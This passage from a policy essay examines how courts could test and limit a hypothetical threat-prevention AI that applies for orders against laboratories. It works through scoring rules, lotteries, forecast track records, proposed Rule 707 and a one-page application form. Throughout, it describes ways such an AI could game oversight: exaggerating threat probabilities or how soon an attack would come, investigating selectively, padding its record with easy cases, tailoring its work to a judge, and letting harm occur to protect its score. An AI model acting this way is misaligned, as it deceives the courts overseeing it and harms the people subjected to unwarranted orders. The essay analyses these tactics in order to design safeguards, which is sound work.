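Protective orders work well for trade secrets, because an outside expert can usually understand the code without the company's competitors seeing it. Secret evidence about a laboratory is harder to handle, because the people who could explain it often must not see it. *NovaFabric* lets the owner of a record remove secrets and attach a signed statement about the removal, so an auditor can still confirm the rest is genuine. But the removed passage might contain an innocent explanation, so someone working for the court should see the full version.

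Checks also take time. One person would need almost ten hours to check 59 claims, though ten people could do it in an hour. Re-analysing samples might take days. The defence in *Pickett* was still trying to get the code 22 months after the expert's testimony, long enough for seven consecutive 90-day orders to expire. Courts can avoid some of this delay by testing the AI's methods and agreeing on access before an urgent case arises.

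Whether the remaining delay is worthwhile depends on when an attack would come. Suppose the threat probability is 25%, and a week of checks would expose half of the unwarranted orders without clearing any real threats. Count an unwarranted order as a loss of 1 and a missed threat as a loss of 3, in line with the panel's threshold. If *q* is the chance that a real attack would happen during that week:

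average loss avoided by checking = 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.375

average loss from waiting = 0.25 × 3 × *q* = 0.75 × *q*

The checks are worth waiting for if *q* is below 50%. If a real attack were equally likely on any of the next 90 days, *q* would be about 8%. An AI that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore have a reason to exaggerate how soon the attack would come, so the panel should check the evidence for the timing first.

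## How can a court tell whether the AI's threat probabilities deserve belief?

The panel can only judge the AI's threat probabilities by looking at many of them together, as people do with weather forecasts. No document can confirm that a probability of 25% is right. The outcome of a single case can't either, because even when 25% is correct, nothing happens three times out of four. Unlike a weather forecast, though, a prevention AI's forecast can lead to an order that stops the attack, and then nobody learns whether the attack would have happened without the order.

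### Grading a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, about a quarter of the threats it rates at 25% should turn out to be real. Discrimination is the ability to give real threats higher probabilities than harmless cases. If 10% of threats are real, an AI that assigns 10% to every threat is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its forecasts would not help the panel choose between laboratories.

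The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the threat was real and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. If 10% of threats are real, an AI that always says 25% has an expected score of:

0.1 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1125

An AI that honestly says 10% can expect:

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09

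The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and all other scores are negative. With natural logarithms, always saying 25% gives an expected score of −0.40 in this example, and always saying 10% gives −0.33. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most on confident mistakes. An AI that says 0% before an attack gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but its logarithmic score is minus infinity, and no number of later successes can raise its average. A court that mainly fears false reassurance might therefore prefer the logarithmic score.

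Both methods are proper scoring rules. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that under such a rule, an expert gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

Scoring an AI's forecasts encourages honesty only if the AI cares about nothing except its score. The computer scientist Boutilier studied experts who also care about the decision, and found that they usually have an incentive to misreport. Under the Brier score, an AI that believes *p* but states *f* makes its expected score worse by (*f* − *p*)², so the penalty for saying 25% instead of 10% is 0.0225. If an order is worth more to the AI than that penalty, it will exaggerate. Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which adjusts the expert's reward to offset its interest in the decision. To design one, a court would need a good idea of how much the AI values each order.

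Good calibration also doesn't show that the AI investigated properly. The AI that won 40 orders in 100 cases by investigating selectively was perfectly calibrated. It gave a 25% probability of a threat in its applications, a quarter of them concerned real threats, and the 60 cases it dropped were all harmless. Its average Brier score over the 100 cases would be 0.075, whereas a thorough investigation would have brought the score close to zero. A court that scored every case the AI examined, including those it dropped, would therefore give it a reason to keep investigating.

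### When a warning prevents its own test

Suppose the AI honestly estimates a 90% chance of an attack, the panel grants the order, and the order prevents the attack. If the court records this as a 90% forecast followed by no attack, the AI gets a Brier score of 0.81. If it had said 25%, the panel would still have granted the order, and the score would have improved to 0.06. An AI trained on such scores would learn to state the lowest probability that still gets the order granted.

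*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that change what they predict. In one of its examples, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down.

Sometimes no forecast can be right, as when a plot will certainly succeed unless the panel acts. If the AI puts the chance of an attack at 25% or more, the panel grants the order and there is no attack. If the AI gives a lower figure, the panel refuses and the attack goes ahead.

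The solution is to make a separate forecast for each possible ruling, such as a 90% chance of an attack if the panel refuses the order and 2% if it grants it. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts like these have a right answer, roughly as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the ruling. That condition could fail if the plotters learned of the 90% figure and sped up or gave up regardless of the ruling. The court could reduce this risk by keeping the figure confidential.

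A threat probability is the chance of harm if the panel refuses the order. The panel should also ask for the chance of harm if it grants the order. An order that would cut the chance of an attack from 25% to 20% is much harder to justify than one that would cut it to 2%.

But the panel can only grant or refuse, so it can test only one of the two forecasts. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a decision-maker relying on one forecaster will find and take the best option. The forecaster may do better by lying about the option it wants the decision-maker to reject, because nobody will check that forecast.

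A prevention AI would usually be tempted to exaggerate in favour of orders. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 10% if the panel refuses the order and 1% if it grants it. If the AI reports both chances honestly, the panel refuses, and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.09 (lower is better). If it claims that the chance after a refusal is 25%, the panel grants the order. The court then scores only the honest 1% forecast and never tests the 25%, so the expected score is about 0.01. The AI gains from this exaggeration even if its only aim is a good accuracy score, because an order makes the future easier to predict.

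### Deciding some cases by lottery

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that choosing between options at random can restore the incentive to be honest. The decision-maker has to give every option some chance of being chosen, and divide each score by the probability that the chosen option had.

Suppose the panel grants 95% of strong applications and refuses the other 5% by lottery. When it refuses, the court multiplies the AI's score by 20 (1/0.05). When it grants the order, the court multiplies the score by about 1.05 (1/0.95). Each of the AI's two forecasts then has an average weight of exactly 1, whichever ruling the panel favors, so the AI can no longer escape the penalty for an inflated 25% forecast by winning the order. Chen and colleagues also prove that the lottery is necessary, because no scoring method strictly rewards honesty about every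 option if some option has no chance of being chosen.

A smaller lottery makes the scores more erratic. If the panel refuses only one strong application in 1,000, the court has to multiply that case's score by 1,000, so one unlucky forecast could outweigh years of good ones. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people often cannot commit to choosing a bad enough option at random, and that training an AI with tiny probabilities takes enormous amounts of data.

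There is also a strong ethical objection to deciding some applications at random. Across 1,000 applications with a true 25% chance of an attack, refusing 5% at random would let through about 12 or 13 attacks to keep the AI honest about its probabilities. Granting weak applications at random would be just as hard to defend to the owner of a harmless laboratory. Judges normally have to give reasons that concern the person in front of them, which a lottery can't provide. Doctors do assign treatments at random in trials, but usually with the patient's consent and when they don't know which treatment is better.

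A lottery is easiest to justify near the panel's own threshold of 25%. The panel considers granting and refusing equally bad at that point, so by its own standard a random choice is no worse on average than either. But if the lottery covered only applications between 20% and 30%, an AI could avoid it by claiming a 40% probability. The court could instead draw lots between a full suspension and daily inspections, so that nobody went unprotected. It would learn what happens under inspection, but not what would have happened if nobody had acted.

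### Rewarding results, or a rival's mistakes

Another approach gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, imagine a firm that pays an adviser in shares, so that the adviser wants to recommend whatever is best for the firm. A developer could similarly remove a prevention AI's reason to exaggerate by training it to minimise the panel's losses from unwarranted orders and missed threats.

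But the panel would be getting advice instead of a tested probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the scheme can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and how well it should turn out on average, if the adviser is to keep recommending the best option. If the AI recommended an order, nothing would test its claims about what would happen if the court refused it. The court would also have to find out which orders were unwarranted, as with a liberty advocate rewarded for accurate rulings. Hudson notes that a decision-maker's goals are often hard to specify, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes those goals or the decision-maker's ability to report honestly.

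Boeken and colleagues show how to reward an AI for accuracy without distorting its recommendation. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between the two options, or the AI might recommend the worse one to earn it. At the panel's threshold that difference is zero, so no bonus can be offered in the cases where the AI's probability matters most.

Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how far it beats the other. An order that makes the future more predictable then raises both forecasters' scores equally, so neither gains by steering the panel towards it. Suppose the prevention AI puts the chance of an attack after a refusal at 25%, and a liberty advocate honestly puts it at 10%. A panel that averages the two gets 17.5% and refuses the order. Because the order was refused, the court can test both forecasts, and the AI can expect to score 0.0225 worse than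 the advocate.

This could work well alongside an adversarial hearing, but Hudson's main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy environment. If the two AIs had correlated errors, both might report 25%, and neither would lose any points. The scheme also doesn't address an AI that puts more weight on getting the order than on winning.

### How little a few quiet years prove

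Suppose the AI puts the probability of harm at 25% in several applications, the panel refuses them all, and no harm follows. If 25% was right every time and the cases were independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without harm would be 0.75ⁿ. For 11 cases that is 4.2%, just under the 5% level at which researchers conventionally reject a claim. A stated probability of 1% takes far longer to test, because 0.99ⁿ doesn't fall below 5% until *n* reaches 299. A panel that refused five such applications a year would need a little over two years to test the 25% figure and about 60 years to test the 1% figure.

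Even those numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if no harm occurs. If the true chance of harm is 10%, 11 refusals in a row will pass without harm only 31% of the time. The panel would need about 40 refusals to have a four-in-five chance of exposing the AI's exaggeration, which it would do if five or fewer ended in harm. On average, four of those 40 refusals would end in an attack.

The cases also have to be independent. An application about 40 laboratories counts as one case if the AI alleges a single plot. Ten applications that rely on the same mistaken informant count for little more than one.

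When there are enough cases to compare, Boeken and colleagues offer a way to stop the AI from profiting by making the future more predictable. The court groups similar forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and how often harm occurred, and subtracts an allowance for chance. If harm followed four of 40 refusals in which the AI had said 25%, the result would be:

(0.10 − 0.25)² − (0.10 × 0.90) / 39 ≈ 0.020

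An accurate forecaster would average zero however unpredictable the cases were. But the calculation still covers only the ruling that the panel actually made.

Refused cases are also not a random sample. A panel that always followed its threshold would never refuse an application with a stated 25% chance of harm, so it would never collect the 11 cases it needs. Suppose instead that the panel uses its own judgement. The AI makes 40 applications at 25%, and exactly 10 concern real threats. The panel correctly identifies 20 of the harmless ones and refuses them. A court that treated these as 20 independent cases, each with a 25% chance of harm, would calculate only a 0.3% chance that all 20 would pass without harm. It would conclude that the AI had exaggerated, even though 25% was right for the 40 applications as a whole.

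### Other ways to test the forecasts

Once an order takes effect, inspectors can look for signs that an attack was being prepared. This would let the court test forecasts in cases where it granted the order, which is where it most needs to test them. Finding a plot would not prove that the attack would have happened, since the plot might have failed or its members might have given up. Inspectors' mistakes could also make a bad forecast look accurate. If 10 of 100 laboratories are dangerous, and inspectors find all 10 but also mistake 10% of the harmless ones for threats, they will report 19. An AI that said 19% every time would then seem perfectly calibrated, even though its estimate was nearly double the true rate. Inspectors should therefore decide in advance what would count as a plot, and should not know the AI's estimate.

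Near misses, such as a theft of a dangerous microbe that police happen to interrupt, are more common than attacks and would give the court more data. But somebody has to decide how close each one came to disaster, and nobody knows what share would have ended in an attack. The AI shouldn't classify them, because it could improve its record by treating every suspicious incident as a near miss.

The court could also ask the AI related questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether a laboratory will take delivery of a second fermenter by Friday. The AI could answer hundreds of these a year. A poor score would be a good reason to distrust its threat probabilities, but a good score would be less informative, because the AI might predict purchases well and still misjudge whether they indicate a threat.

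If nobody acts on a forecast, preventive measures can't obscure whether it was right. The AI could give an independent custodian a probability for every laboratory it watches, and the custodian could keep the numbers sealed until the outcomes were known. Sealed forecasts can't win the AI an order, so it has less reason to exaggerate. However, an AI that could tell which forecasts were sealed might be honest only in those. And a custodian who learned that the AI saw a 60% chance of mass killing could hardly keep that forecast sealed, so sealed forecasts would probably have to be limited to minor or unlikely harms.

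Testing the AI on old cases is faster, provided it doesn't already know how they ended. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, used several filters to keep later information from a forecasting system and found that about 1.5% still got through. When Murphy deliberately let the system look up later information, its overall score rose from about 73 to 79, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. A developer who was careless about keeping out later information could make a prevention AI look much better than it was.

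### How well AI systems forecast now

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. ForecastBench, a continuing test, takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, although the difference could be due to chance. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with the AI forecasts. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn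 2026.

A live contest gave a similar result. The forecasting website Metaculus has professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of 10 professionals beat a team of the 10 best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) says he now thinks AI is close to matching the best human forecasters, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that AI could not compete with the best humans.

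The ForecastBench result has drawn criticism, including from a competitor, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the humans in 2024 worked largely alone and did little updating, which is not how they normally forecast. It also points out that one AI's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so the AI may have done little more than copy them.

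*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) investigated the problem of forecasters copying market prices. Of 527 ForecastBench entries, including the superforecasters', 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. This matters to a court because no market sets a price on whether a particular laboratory is preparing an attack.

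More elaborate systems do better even without a market price to copy. Murphy's system scored 77.1 on market questions when it didn't see the price, compared with 81.5 for the price alone. With the price and some final adjustments, it scored 85.2 and significantly beat the market, which none of the four rival systems in the comparison did. So at least one AI system can forecast fairly well from evidence it finds itself, though not as well as a market that pools many people's judgement.

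### From car sales to secret plots

Skill at forecasting ordinary events may carry over only partly to rare threats. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, forecasters typically had to predict things like how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. They could look up earlier sales figures and similar companies' filings. A prevention AI would have few past attacks to learn from, and the people it was watching might be hiding evidence.

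Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) is enthusiastic about AI forecasting but notes that there is less data on how it handles long-term, society-wide or "truly weird" events. Its author asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that they probably weren't good at this kind of question. He may be right, but his response also shows how easily people can dismiss a forecast they dislike when nobody has tested the forecaster on similar questions. A panel could dismiss an accurate warning in the same way.

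Near-term accuracy may not settle disagreements about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* followed up 169 people who had made forecasts in 2022 about dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. If a prevention AI and a liberty advocate had equally good records, the panel could not use those records to choose between their threat probabilities.

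The choice of questions can also distort a comparison. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty explained 62% of the variation in scores. An AI scored on easy cases might therefore look better than an agency scored on hard ones, so a court should compare them on the same cases.

Correcting an AI's probabilities can also make some of them less accurate. If events the AI rates at 25% happen 13% of the time, a court could read its 25% as 13%. But Murphy found that using a single correction for all kinds of question could pull good extreme forecasts too far towards the middle, especially where the events were very rare or very common. A correction based on elections and share prices might turn an accurate 1% threat probability into 5%. Murphy avoided this by adjusting the forecasts separately for each source of questions. A court would need a separate adjustment for each kind of threat,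 but would have far fewer cases to base it on.

### A record that would be worth showing to a panel

A usable track record would come from an independent custodian, because the AI could otherwise choose which forecasts to include. It would need several parts, and the AI could try to get around each of them:

| What the record contains | What this guards against | How the AI could still game it |
|---|---|---|
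| A dated forecast for every case examined, including dropped ones | Reporting only successes | Examine hundreds of obviously harmless laboratories |
| The score from simply stating the usual rate for each kind of case | Credit for easy forecasts | Influence which cases count as the same kind |
| The share of real threats at each stated probability | Regular exaggeration near the threshold | Give strong and weak cases the same number |
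| Advance rules for what counts as a real threat, and who applied them | Reclassifying failures as near misses | Word forecasts so that almost any finding would confirm them |
| Separate results for high-stakes cases and for the current version of the AI | Relying on minor cases or an older model's reputation | Stay honest until a case is important enough |

Adding easy cases can greatly improve an AI's average score. An AI with a Brier score of 0.1125 on 100 difficult cases could add 900 plainly harmless ones, forecast almost zero for each, and lower its average to about 0.011. Comparing the AI with a forecaster that states the usual rate for each kind of case would expose this, because that forecaster would also score almost perfectly on the 900.

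Mixing strong and weak cases is harder to detect. Suppose the AI correctly believes that 50 threats each have a 45% chance of being real and another 50 each have a 5% chance. If it reports 25% for all 100, a quarter turn out to be real and its calibration looks perfect. Its Brier score would be 0.1875, worse than the 0.1475 that honest forecasts would have scored. But the court would see only that the AI had failed to tell strong cases from weak ones, and could not be sure the failure was deliberate.

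Like a liberty advocate, a prevention AI could also build credibility with honest forecasts, then exaggerate in the case most important to its goals. One exaggeration after 500 honest forecasts would hardly change its average accuracy. Frequent updates make the problem worse because each new version may behave differently. If the developer replaced the AI every six months, no version would accumulate the 299 refused cases needed to test a stated 1% probability.

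If the court scored forecasts only by whether an attack occurred, an AI that wanted a good score might even let harm happen. Suppose it puts the chance of an attack at 60% and the panel refuses the order. A routine tip to the police might still stop the plot, but it would make the AI's forecast look worse. The court should therefore give the AI credit for a real threat whenever independent investigators confirm the plot, even if someone stopped it in time.

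## What limits should courts put on submissions written by an AI?

The most useful limit is probably a short standard form on which a prevention AI must state how widely it searched, what it found against its own case and what a milder measure would achieve. Courts and legislatures already have some rules on AI-generated evidence, court filings and police reports, and are drafting more. Nearly all of these rules are designed for a person using AI as a tool, and mainly guard against mistakes.

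### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. The party offering an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. An expert who relies on an AI must meet these tests. It is unclear whether Rule 702 also applies when a party submits the AI's output without an expert, or through a witness who merely "pressed the button", as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) puts it.

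The committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, wrote Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 applied the four Rule 702 tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because it wanted to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

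The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and many were critical. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the term, read literally, covers a computer printout. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected that judges would have to adapt a vocabulary made for human experts to models and algorithms. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by a Florida business lawyer, argued that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion.

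The Justice Department doubted that the rule was needed because, in its view, Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and the problem is speculative, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without human experts. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

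In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI produced it, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find the result unreliable unless studies show a low error rate. Such studies would be hard to produce for a prevention AI, because there are too few real plots to measure how many it misses.

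The committee then decided not to advance the rule. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to ask whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. As of early December, no published decision from the symposium is known. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that, even if the rule survives, no version could take effect for more than three years.

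Rule 707 would probably not apply to a prevention application. The revised title limits it to evidence presented at trial, and the federal evidence rules mostly don't apply when a judge issues a search warrant. The rule also relies on an opponent who receives notice and then attacks the evidence, and an ex parte hearing has no opponent. The committee's draft rule on deepfakes has the same problem, because the opponent must present evidence of fabrication before the court will inquire. The committee is holding that draft in reserve. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge.

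A panel could still borrow questions from the committee's explanatory note, such as which records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it.

### Invented citations and AI-drafted police reports

Courts have acted faster against lawyers who file AI-written arguments citing nonexistent cases. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 decisions about AI-invented material by November 2025.

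The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court considered two cases together. In a housing case, a barrister had cited five non-existent authorities. In a claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers who use AI must check its output against authoritative sources. It listed penalties ranging from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings and referral to the police, and it referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also warned that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to make sure people followed it.

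American courts have chosen different rules. Some require lawyers to disclose that they used AI. An advisory committee of the New York courts opposed both bans and disclosure duties, and preferred to treat a lawyer's signature as a promise that the document contains nothing fictitious (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel*, 2026). Connecticut's judges require filers to verify every citation and all evidence that a generative AI produces, or risk losing the case (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). A federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

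Police reports are closer to a prevention application, since they can lead directly to someone's detention. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose in a report if AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign the report to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings the draft was based on.

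All these rules depend on a person who knows the facts or can look them up. An officer can remember whether a driver stumbled, and a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists. A prevention AI's application could pass all these checks, but the panel would still not know what the AI had left out. Its citations would be genuine, and its disclosure would be complete because everyone would already know that an AI wrote it.

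California's rule on first drafts is worth copying. If an early draft mentioned that a laboratory had a vaccine project and the final application did not, a liberty advocate could ask why. An AI could get around the rule by deciding what to include before it writes anything, so finding nothing damaging in the drafts would prove less than finding something.

### Length, speed and numbers

A cap on length stops an AI from persuading by volume. It has the best experimental support of any limit here, because the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers restricted the AI to roughly human speed and length. A short application is also easier to check.

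But a cap on claims makes it easier for the AI to be selective, because it can fill a short application with the worst 12 of the 10,000 records it read. A longer application might have included weak evidence that would have given the panel doubts. Courts that cap claims should therefore also require the AI to state how many records it read, as in "12 of 10,000 records".

A delay between the panel's questions and the AI's replies would do little by itself, since the AI could use the time to polish its answers. Limiting the number of applications is more promising. In the running example of 100 cases, the AI investigated selectively and filed 40 applications, 10 of them about real threats. If the court accepted only 15, then to stop all 10 threats the AI would have to rule out at least 25 of the 30 harmless laboratories as threats before filing, and the court would issue at most five unwarranted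 orders.

A strict quota of 15 would shut out at least five real threats in a year with 20. The court could let the AI exceed the quota if the AI showed that it had carried out the standard checks in every case already filed.

### Separating observation, inference and argument

A fixed form can stop an AI from presenting a conclusion as something it observed, such as writing that a dangerous microbe "was detected" when something only "resembles" one. The form can also require one entry for each source document, so that the AI can't turn a single purchase into several claims.

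The evidence for forms is indirect, because nobody has tested one on an AI with a stake in the ruling. The AI assistant for default judgments reduced reviewers' errors by working through a fixed list of legal requirements, and the detailed law on searches may explain why judges resisted hindsight bias.

The order of the entries could also matter, because the first number judges hear can anchor them. The AI's threat probability should therefore come last, and panel members could write down their own estimates before they see it. To make sensible estimates, they would need the usual rate for similar cases, which an independent custodian could supply.

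Forms work badly for some kinds of evidence. Twenty weak signals might together justify an order even though each looks trivial on its own line. The form should therefore include a space where the AI can combine them and state how much more likely the whole pattern is if the threat is real than if it isn't. The panel would then know which calculation to have someone check.

### Writing for one judge

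A ban on tailoring would stop an AI from adapting its application to the judge who will read it. If the AI only tailors its wording, the ban would achieve little, since personalised arguments were barely more persuasive in the large 2025 study. An AI could do much more harm by tailoring its investigation to the judge's threshold for granting applications.

Suppose single judges hear the cases, and half of them grant at 20% while the other half grant at 40%. As before, 10 in 100 cases are real. An AI that knows the judge can stop investigating as soon as the evidence meets that judge's threshold:

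| What the AI knows | Evidence it aims for | Orders per 100 cases | Unwarranted orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is lenient | 20% | 50 | 40 |
| The judge is strict | 40% | 25 | 15 |
| Nothing, and it aims low | 20% | 25 on average | 20 |
| Nothing, and it aims high | 40% | 25 | 15 |

If the AI knows the judge, it wins an average of 27.5 unwarranted orders. If it doesn't, aiming low and aiming high win the same number of orders, but when it aims low, strict judges refuse every application, so it stops only half the real threats. An AI trying to prevent harm would therefore aim high, which leaves 15 unwarranted orders.

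A court can get this benefit by assigning the judge at random after the AI files, without proving that the AI tailored its submission. The method fails if every judge has the same published threshold or if only one judge is available at night. The AI can still adapt to the judge in legitimate ways. For example, a judge with no scientific training may need a longer explanation of what a fermenter does, and the AI can provide it in reply to a question on the record.

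### Private contact

Conversation made AI models more persuasive in the 2025 study. A private conversation would also let the AI make claims that a liberty advocate never hears and nobody can check later. Judges must already avoid most private contact with one side of a case, and the same rule should cover a prevention AI.

A total ban on questions would go too far. The US surveillance court does much of its useful work by questioning the government about draft applications. A panel could put its questions in writing, keep the replies and send copies of both to the advocate.

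A less obvious risk is that a judge might ask an AI assistant to summarise the application or draft the order. If the assistant is a copy of the prevention AI, or shares its training, the judge is in effect discussing the case privately with something very like the applicant. The court should use a different model for this work and keep a record of what the judge asked.

### The strongest evidence against the application

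A duty to state the best contrary evidence directly addresses the risk that the AI will leave it out. US surveillance law and the rules for criminal prosecutors impose similar duties. The form can make an omission easier to prove, because the AI would have to give a short answer that an advocate could compare with the files.

If an AI must disclose contrary evidence, the form should give that evidence its own space and keep the AI's reply elsewhere. In a 1999 review of persuasion research, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raise an objection and rebut it tend to persuade more than one-sided messages, while those that leave the objection unanswered tend to persuade slightly less. An AI that could answer the contrary evidence immediately might therefore gain from disclosing it, especially if it chose an objection that was easy to answer.

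Requiring an AI to name evidence against its own case has a drawback when the application is sound. Even an AI with overwhelming evidence would have to name something, and a cautious panel might give a trivial doubt too much weight. Letting the AI state how much the contrary evidence lowers its estimate would help, although the AI could understate the figure.

### A human who signs

A human signature gives the court someone to question and punish, but it has not reliably prevented errors. FBI agents and supervisors signed off on surveillance applications that still contained hundreds of errors, and some lawyers keep signing court filings that cite nonexistent cases.

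A signature is more useful if it certifies specific checks. If a 12-claim application takes two hours to check, one person can check about four in a working day. If they sign 40, the court can tell they aren't doing the checks. Courts should punish signers for claiming checks they didn't do, not for signing a reasonable application that turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, people might refuse to sign true warnings, or sign everything for fear of being blamed if an attack happens.

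A signer who works for the AI's operator may also be under pressure to approve. An independent official would have less reason to approve weak cases but would need full access to the AI's records.

### A one-page application

This is how a form might look in the fictional case of the 40 laboratories. The details and estimates are invented.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure requested | Suspend 40 private biology laboratories for 90 days |
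| Observations, with sources | 1. On 3 September, a purchasing service shared by the 40 laboratories ordered a machine that could help spread a pathogen (invoice). 2. The service has no record of which laboratory received it (delivery log). |
| Extent of search | The AI opened 1,200 purchase records and cites two documents. It opened no project records, to avoid warning staff. |
| Inference | Of comparable past referrals, 10% were real. Such equipment appeared in 12 of 20 real cases and 36 of 180 harmless ones, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3. |
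| Strongest contrary evidence, without reply | Vaccine researchers often use this machine, and nine of the laboratories have public grants for vaccine work. |
| Who would bear the cost | Staff and patients who depend on at least 39 harmless laboratories |
| Milder measure | One week of inspections at all 40 laboratories |
| Timing | If the threat is real, there is an 8% chance of a release within seven days. |
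| Argument, up to 50 words | Inspectors cannot visit every laboratory at once. The first visits could warn the attacker, who might then destroy evidence or bring the release forward. |
| Chance of a release | 25% if the panel refuses, 9% with inspections, 5% with suspension |
| Human signature | The duty officer checked both documents and the odds calculation but not the other purchase records. |

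By the AI's own figures, inspections would achieve four fifths of the reduction in risk without closing any laboratory for 90 days. The panel might never have considered inspections if the application had been free-form. It can also see that nobody has read the project records, and ask whether an official could get them from the grant agency without alerting the laboratories.

The form doesn't guarantee accurate numbers. An AI arguing for a suspension could write 20% for inspections instead of 9%, and the panel would have little way to tell. But the figure would be on record, and a court that ordered inspections in enough cases could eventually compare such estimates with the results.

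### Could a form suppress a true warning?

Any limit strict enough to hold back a misleading argument will sometimes hold back a sound one. Since the panel considers a missed threat three times as bad as an unwarranted order, limits that prevented 12 of the 30 unwarranted orders would be worthwhile if they stopped fewer than four of the 10 justified ones. If the AI applied for orders only in the 10 justified cases, limits could only do harm, so the argument for them is weaker when the AI has a long and well-tested record.

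If a court limits the length of submissions, the AI could attach its full evidence in an annex, which the advocate would read and the panel would open only to answer a particular question. This keeps the information available without letting its bulk influence the panel. However, an advocate short of time might miss the one page that proves the threat is real, so the AI should be able to point to it.

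In an emergency, an AI needs different exceptions from a human applicant. A police officer may have no time to write a full application, but an AI can complete the form in seconds. The delay comes from the human signature and the checks, so an emergency procedure should postpone those but still require every entry on the form. For example, a judge could order a 48-hour closure on an unsigned application. The order would lapse unless an official signed the application and the panel heard the case within that time. The court should also count how often the AI claims an emergency, because it could otherwise avoid the signature by calling everything urgent.

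### Persuasion within the form

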